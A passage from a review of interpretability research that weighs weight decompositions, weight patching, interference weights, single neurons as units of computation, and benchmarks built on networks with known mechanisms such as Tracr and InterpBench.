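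They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit for the same probability of "o". With only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects on text around emoticons but more on text in general. They chose emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them, so the result doesn't show how often such an edit would work. The edit's effect is good evidence that this piece detects the start of an emoticon, but several other pieces do too, so it may be only part of a unit.

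### Scale and simplicity

VPD takes a lot of compute even for a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model itself. When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers nevertheless called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. In a discussion of the same work, one of them said they did not know whether VPD could in practice separate two circuits that are both active on nearly all tokens.

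In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey save computation by decomposing only the weights that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large catch-all piece. They used this method to extract a submodel for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, from a four-layer transformer.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of computational simplicity, and they rely on low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins. More computing power would not supply such a measure. A computation that uses few weights on an input may still need a long description, because its pieces can interact in complicated ways at the nonlinear steps.

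A complete mechanism may need several rank-one pieces, so the pieces have to be grouped. The researchers' grouping method has a setting that balances the number of groups against their complexity, and they did not tune it carefully. The method also considers only pieces that are important at the same token position, so it could fail to join the query and key pieces of an induction head. A different measure of simplicity or a different grouping could produce different units from the same weights.

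### Where a capability is stored

A component may score highly in activation patching because its own weights hold a capability, or because signals from earlier components converge there. Studying weights can also help separate these two roles. In *Weight Patching* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare a base model with a version of it that follows instructions better after further training. They give both models the same prompt, copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model, and measure how much of the tuned model's internal state this recovers.

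To measure that state, they average the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without an instruction. They then calculate how similar the stream at a chosen layer and position is to the direction of this average difference. A component's score is the share of the gap between the base and tuned models that closes when they copy the component's weights. This score has the same form as the recovery score in activation patching.

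Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so Sun and colleagues estimate the scores for neurons from gradients. This works like attribution patching, except that it uses changes in weights instead of activations.

Patching activations and patching weights can give different results. Suppose further training changes an early neuron so that it writes an instruction signal, which a later head collects using unchanged weights. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model into the original model restores the signal, so the head gets a high score. Copying the head's weights has no effect, because training didn't change them. Copying the neuron's weights restores the signal and identifies where training stored the change.

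Sun and colleagues used both kinds of patching to study instruction following. They concluded that the signal probably starts in components in early layers, that attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and that later components turn it into a response. When merging several specialised models, they also used the scores to choose which weights to take from each. This method had the best average performance in their tests.

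A "source" is defined relative to the two models, so if the base model already has a capability and further training doesn't change the relevant weights, those weights score zero. Copying one component at a time can also miss changes that work only in combination. Researchers still choose heads and neurons as the parts in advance, so the method can show which of them contain a change but not whether they are the right units.

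### Weights that interfere

Some weights may affect the output without belonging to any mechanism that training favoured. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They described the model in terms of tokens, positions, output logits and transcoder features, and computed a "virtual weight" for each direct connection between these elements.

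For example, the virtual weight from an input token to an output token is the dot product of the first token's embedding and the second token's output direction. The model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions in its residual stream, so these vectors have to overlap, and some connections are large by accident. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", other parts of the model outweigh this connection, and the model correctly predicts "E".

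Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions. For a weight w that feeds the logit of token j, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j),

where s is the activation of the source and p_j is the probability of the token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000008, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. A large weight can therefore matter very little. The other score, helpfulness, is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. It is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse.

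Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights increased the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.07. The most effective weights were almost all helpful. In a sample from each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights, however, were a mix of helpful and harmful ones. A weight's influence on the output is therefore not enough to show that it belongs to a mechanism that training favoured. A full account of what the model computes includes the harmful weights, but they may not be part of what it learned to do.

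Filtering out interference did not leave a simple model. There were about 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of a random sample were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping only 1 per cent of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would allow a sparser description. They expect similar interference among the pieces found by APD and VPD, because those pieces also communicate through the residual stream. Even if the pieces were the right ones, a large weight between two of them might not be part of a mechanism.

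## Single neurons as units

Autoencoders, transcoders and weight decompositions all construct new units for describing a network. In 2026 several groups returned to using the network's own neurons as units. Describing a network by its neurons requires no second model and introduces no reconstruction error, so if neurons turn out to be good enough units, much of the apparatus for learning features is unnecessary.

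The case for treating single neurons as units of computation combines three claims. The first is that neurons are sparse in effect, meaning only a small share of them matters to any one prediction. The second is that they are describable, meaning a short description predicts when a neuron is active and what it does. The third is that they are fundamental, meaning the network computes in steps that correspond to neurons and not to some other set of directions. The first two claims could be true without the third.

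### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, reported in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared such circuits with circuits of autoencoder features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four kinds of subject–verb agreement, such as completing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have". They ranked components by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their means. On 40 new pairs, they measured how much of the logit difference the circuit preserved, and how much remained when they removed only the circuit.

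Arora and colleagues made two changes that left neurons competitive with autoencoder features. First, they used neuron activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which earlier comparisons had used. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its effect is spread over many output coordinates. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with relevance propagation. About 200 neurons then preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Autoencoder circuits of the same size did about equally well.

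The connections between neurons were less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. An account of how the neurons interact would therefore be long, even though the list of neurons is short.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment, in the chat version of the same Llama model. Attribution selected 257 neurons for the prompt. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Rescaling all the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in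 most of 50 similar questions.

A different method found the same intermediate step in a different model, so that step is unlikely to be an artefact of transcoders. But neurons and autoencoder features did equally well on the test, so the result doesn't establish which of them are the network's units. It only gives a reason to prefer whichever takes less compute.

### How many neurons a model uses

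A circuit for one task doesn't show how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire studied this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. At each layer and token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

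This model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 per cent is enough for the same loss. The model is therefore still sparse, though somewhat less so than the headline figure would imply.

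The reply also repeats the measurement in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and gives the number of neurons each model needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
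| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

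These numbers are compatible with a 200-neuron circuit for agreement, because the circuit only has to preserve the difference between two logits, while this test requires preserving everything the model predicts. They are also upper limits, because both studies ranked neurons by activation strength, and ranking them by influence might require fewer. Still, for reading a model's whole computation on a token, the number of active neurons matters more than their share, and that number is large and growing.

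### One main job

An automated OpenAI study in 2023 found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports a far higher figure for Qwen3-32B. Neurons in modern models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the essay counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

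Cammarata, who helped start the 2023 project, attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role extends to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these uses were unrelated.

The best evidence for this view comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. So were those in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not combine unrelated things.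 This counts against superposition as the cause of the original network's hard-to-interpret neurons, because a shortage of neurons should have forced the smaller versions to combine unrelated features.

The 90 per cent figure is much less certain because, as Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. Some apparently unrelated activations of a "Titanic" neuron turned out to occur where the next word was "boat". The link is plausible, but researchers who look for links after seeing the examples will often find one, so testing a description on new text gives better evidence.

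Tigges and colleagues ran such tests. They looked at which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
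- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy contrast, because even a description as vague as "place names" would rule out most of it. The 73 per cent is a share of a ceiling, so if the ceiling is below 100 per cent, the share of all the damage is below 73 per cent. The third result is more impressive, because a vague description would be unlikely to produce record activations.

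Other studies found neurons harder to describe. *Sparse Transformer* tested whether a language model could use a description of a neuron to tell examples that activate the neuron from examples that don't. Neurons in a model trained to use few at a time scored 0.866. This was 43 per cent higher than in an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary model's neurons scored about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, and a stronger model might have written better ones.

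*DUNE* (2026) splits single neurons into subunits. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one neuron responded to both web styling and conversational prose, and another responded to chemical, biological and software-related passages. But the method found 24 subunits in a neuron whose single description already scored 0.93, so the number of subunits is a poor measure of how many functions a neuron has.

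*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) give better explanations than neurons. Cammarata, who blames the architecture of early networks, can accommodate this result, but the account would then apply only to well-designed networks.

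### Strong and weak activations

Descriptions of neurons mostly concern their strongest activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, these are also the ones that matter, because most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, had found nearly the opposite in the image classifier ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded its impact I(x) on each test image x, which is the average of the changes in accuracy and loss, each scaled by its total over all images. They then sorted the images by how strongly they activated the channel and computed

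top impact(β) = sum of |I(x)| over the top fraction β of images / sum of |I(x)| over all images.

If every image mattered equally, this would equal β.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Strong activations have more impact than average, especially in later layers, but the weakest 90 per cent of activations account for over two-thirds of the total. Weaker activations can also mean something different. One neuron responded to snow and skiing when strongly active and to dog-like animals when less active. Someone who believes in recursive generalisation might connect the two through sled dogs, but the activations alone would not show whether the neuron has one function or two.

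The two studies examined different kinds of network and also measured different things. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 6 of 100 inputs, and ablating it raises the loss by 10 on each of those 6. On 47 of the other inputs, ablating it raises the loss by 1, and on the remaining 47 it lowers the loss by 1. The absolute effects add up to 60 + 94 = 154, and the strong activations account for only 39 per cent of that total. But if a researcher removes only the weak activations and averages the change in loss, their effects cancel and they seem not to matter. The 2.9 per cent rise in the Qwen model's loss is an average of this kind, so it doesn't rule out many small effects in both directions.

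The figures for ResNet-50 may also understate the role of strong activations. Setting a channel to zero removes any roughly constant amount it contributes on every image, which does damage even on images that activate the channel weakly.

For testing descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations with values simulated from the description:

score = 1 − (error with simulated activations) / (error with the neuron's mean activation),

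where the error is the total absolute change in loss. A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. Describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", scored more than three times as high as earlier methods. This is a harder test than the 73 per cent recovery in the Qwen model, because it covers the whole range of activations and makes no allowance for a ceiling.

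### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still affect the output in the same way each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret neurons by their output vectors. They use the J-lens, which averages derivatives over many token positions to estimate what a vector inside the network contributes to the output.

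One neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model adds "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't include the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

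The 1 per cent figure depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt the J-lens's average, and they offer a corrected version. The figure is also less surprising than it looks, because a neuron can write only one direction, with a positive or negative sign, so its output will naturally seem more uniform than its inputs.

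The "John" neuron fits the opposing view almost as well. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes each neuron as contributing to several features of the computation, depending on the context. Recognising a password cracker and recognising a Gospel are different steps that both end at this neuron, so it may be two units when judged by its inputs, although it is one when judged by its output.

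On this evidence, facts don't correspond to single neurons either. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they use neurons for detection and steering.

### The text used for testing

Most of these results come from ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another LessWrong post, objects that interpretability is most valuable for unfamiliar situations, where a model may behave in ways nobody anticipated. It suggests testing neurons on gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, attempts to bypass safety training, system prompts, and patterns a model can learn only from the prompt.

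This objection is more a request for evidence than a counterexample, but it has some support. Tigges and colleagues discuss a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. If a mode accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. An adversary or an unusual document could make that mode common.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model can have a similar effect. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons in the experts seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but nobody has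 yet checked.

### The Lion King group

Goodfire illustrated its case for neurons with a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Its researchers used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in Qwen3-32B. When they removed the group, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

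The comparison shows that the group affects the answer. But the model still output the name of a character from the film, so these neurons can't hold all of its information about *The Lion King*. The demonstration also doesn't show whether all 18 were necessary or whether other neurons would have worked as well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined these questions in smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so every one can be tested.

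In the first experiment, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters answered ten two-option questions about capitals. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons with large effects on the margin, the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Setting them to zero reduced the margin by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero barely changed it. The 12 neurons' combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects, and it was much the same on reworded questions. Setting a group chosen on these ten questions to zero also reduced the margin by 24 per cent on ten new ones.

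By the usual standards, this looks like a group that helps the model recall capitals. Yavuz then ran a content-matched control, replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, and the margin changed by at most about 1 per cent. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The neurons supplied a constant that the model's answers relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or Stockholm. They could still carry something common to all the questions, such as the fact that each asks for a capital.

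The second experiment used two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge. This time, the 12 neurons were patched at the last token with their values from a question whose answer is the bridge ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer "flips" if the bridge's logit becomes higher than the right answer's.

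| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips from patching the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flips from patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip an answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Fewest for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 | 7 | 7 |

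The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two separate parts of it could each flip the answer alone. Such alternatives were common when the model's confidence was low. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

Simple addition could explain this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 1.9, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that each suffice. If it starts at 5.4, flipping the answer takes 11 neurons, and any two such sets must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so separate sufficient subsets are not evidence of backups like those for the name movers. The real effects were close to additive, although the effect of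 a subset was somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects.

The content-matched control gave a more positive result here. A group of neurons chosen for one question had little effect on others, even when Yavuz patched it from the matching first-step question. But patching a group with values from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, roughly half as much as patching from the matching first-step question. So about half of the effect came from general disruption rather than from supplying "Simba".

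Disruption alone may be enough to produce "Simba". When these models fail at such questions, they typically answer with the bridge, so it is often the second most likely answer. In the Qwen3-32B demonstration too, removing neurons may only have weakened "Scar". Yavuz did not test those 18 neurons, and the experiments are small, with one random group per question and candidates chosen largely for their individual effects. But they show that beating a random control proves little, because almost any group of neurons with some effect on the output will beat 12 that have none.

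### Groups that recur

A group would be more convincing as a unit if it did the same job across many unrelated prompts. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without choosing any tasks in advance:

1. On each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted token from gradients and kept the top five neurons in each layer.
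2. They connected neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. They used a clustering algorithm to find tightly connected groups, which they call communities.
4. On new prompts, they tested whether removing a community changed the prediction, and whether keeping it preserved the prediction when they removed the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

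One community, made up of six neurons in six layers, promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only these six neurons and four others that are active on most text, out of the 86,016 in those layers, resulted in a median divergence of only 0.053.

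These tests replaced activations with zeros, so a group that supplied a constant could have passed them, as in the capitals experiment. But of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed both tests, 99.7 per cent ended in "an". A constant would have mattered after other words too.

The same example is a problem for the claim that single neurons are fundamental. Removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, which Shilov and colleagues describe as redundant voting. The group as a whole performs the distinct step of promoting words that can follow "an". As with the backup heads, interventions can't settle whether these are six units with the same job or six parts of one unit.

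These communities also leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. The rest may involve computations that aren't sparse in neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

### Whether MLPs need superposition

If MLPs store more features than they have neurons, single neurons can't be the units. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that they don't, at least in a well-trained model that is using most of its capacity. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but gives three reasons why the MLPs should be different. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Correcting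 the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. And when Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model's weights with VPD, the MLPs had fewer pieces still in use than neurons.

Of these reasons, only the count of pieces is a direct measurement, and it comes from one small model and one method. The count suggests that the MLPs had enough neurons for each mechanism to have its own, but it doesn't show that each one did, because a neuron can take part in several mechanisms even without superposition.

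*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect variables to align with single neurons. It proves that if the underlying variables are sparse and activations can't be negative, the best code gives each variable its own neuron when there are enough neurons, and is distributed when there are too few. This could explain why clean neurons are common, without implying that all neurons are clean. But it is unclear how far the proof applies to current language models, because their neurons can be strongly negative or strongly positive, which is why Cammarata had to count poles.

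## Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Nobody has an independent record of how a trained language model's computation is divided into parts, so a researcher who finds a group of neurons with a large effect on the output can only check the finding with more measurements of the same model. If people designed the system, the researcher can know its parts beforehand and count how many a method finds, misses or wrongly adds.

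### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this kind of test on methods from neuroscience. They simulated the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a careless reader might call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" if removing it stopped only that game.

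An engineer wouldn't recognise such a unit. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and a row of these adders does the processor's arithmetic. Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 into the highest digit of a sum, and only Donkey Kong adds numbers that large as it starts. Removing the transistor would stop only that game. The experiment would correctly show that the game needs the transistor, but it wouldn't reveal that the transistor is part of an adder.

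A defender of lesion studies has good reasons to call this a poor experiment, but they depend on knowing which operations to isolate and which transistors to remove together. Engineers know this about the chip because they have its design. Jonas and Kording accept that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also accept that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they consider this only a first step towards understanding. The defender could add that three games are very few and that activation patching is more selective than removal.

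### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights that carry it out, without any training. The transformer's design is therefore known in advance. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

One program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler proceeds roughly as follows:

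1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the tokens determine a variable called is_x, and is_x determines the proportion.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It turns each operation into a block. An MLP sets is_x to 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else, and an attention head averages is_x over the tokens so far.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
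5. It assembles the weight matrices.

The finished model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one for each of the two variables. Every layer must have both attention and an MLP, so the model also has attention at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. A good method should find the working MLP and attention head and ignore the other two.

Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on this program and on one that reverses a list. The methods were ACDC, a gradient score that matches attribution patching except for its sign, and subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components. The table shows roughly how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

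| Program | ACDC | Gradient score | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| Reverse a list | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |

A method with one of the lowest scores didn't necessarily do worse than guessing, because each method returned only a limited set of circuits and Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between them pessimistically. The scores also reflect the mismatch described earlier between using corrupted activations and using an answer key made for activations set to zero, so knowing every weight doesn't determine which edges are necessary.

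### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Compiled transformers differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and their features don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues made them somewhat more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, but they still contained components that do nothing.

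Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. The circuits came from 85 Tracr programs and a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The researchers assigned each step to particular components and trained the network to meet three requirements:

- It gives the right outputs.
- Copying an assigned component's activation from another input changes the output exactly as copying the matching variable would change the program's output.
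- Copying the activation of a component outside the circuit doesn't change the output.

To see why the third requirement is necessary, suppose the program computes 3x + 2, component A holds 3x, and two spare components hold x and −x. If the network adds all three and then adds 2, its answers are right, and patching A has the right effect. But patching only the spare component that holds x also changes the output, so the circuit isn't the whole mechanism. Networks that Gupta and colleagues trained without this requirement had influential components outside the circuit.

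They then compared discovery methods on 16 of the models. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen EAP score 91 per cent of the time, and higher than one from subnetwork probing on nodes 74 per cent of the time. The figure was 56 per cent against EAP-IG and 54 per cent against subnetwork probing on edges, so these two methods did almost as well as ACDC.

EAP may have done poorly because of how the researchers built the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks matched their circuits perfectly. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, EAP did fairly well on a model with a known circuit, while patching each edge did worse than chance. The ranking of methods therefore seems to depend on details of the test, even when the circuit is known.

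The choice of replacement value can also make components outside a circuit look like part of it. Replacing components outside the known circuits one at a time with resampled or mean activations had almost no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros had large effects. In a program that compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a single component outside the circuit changed a median of 75 per cent of outputs.

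Even the correct circuit can fail the usual faithfulness test, which replaces everything outside the circuit at once. When the outside activations were replaced with their means, the known circuits for 14 classification programs gave the right answer between 63 and 100 per cent of the time. For the program that computes the proportion of "x", the circuit's accuracy was zero if answers had to be within 0.05 of the original, and 84 per cent if they could be off by 0.25. Gupta and colleagues attribute such failures to unnatural combinations of activations. Training had replaced only one outside component at a time, so it had not prepared the network for replacing all of them together. When training later models, they replaced a random half of the outside components together, partly to prevent backups from forming. A poor faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is wrong,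 and Geng and colleagues found that a worse circuit can even score higher than the known one.

Known mechanisms can also expose mistakes in learned replacements. Suppose a network first computes whether x and y are both true, then combines the result with z. A single feature that is active when x + y + z exceeds 2 gives the same answer in one step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of error in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the transcoders replaced multi-step chains with sums of one-step circuits. This makes it more likely that the shortened "Copenhagen" path in the earlier attribution graph was also an artefact.

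### Transformers with very few weights

Another approach is to let training find the mechanism but keep it small enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

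The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at a chosen level, and replaced each removed node's activation with its mean. The nodes were very small, such as single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Choosing nodes by gradient attribution gave much larger circuits than training the mask did.

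The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the type of closing mark.

Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. If this account is right, the model should fail to close long nested lists correctly. The complete model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. These failures are better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's small size is.

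Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for harder tasks also contained nodes that took part in several computations.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but these often didn't match what the full model was doing. In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The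 ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences about a man and a woman in which "him" or "her" had to match the first person. A circuit can get these right by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. The full model couldn't have relied on the second rule, because it was also right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, found circuits that failed on the same-gender sentences.

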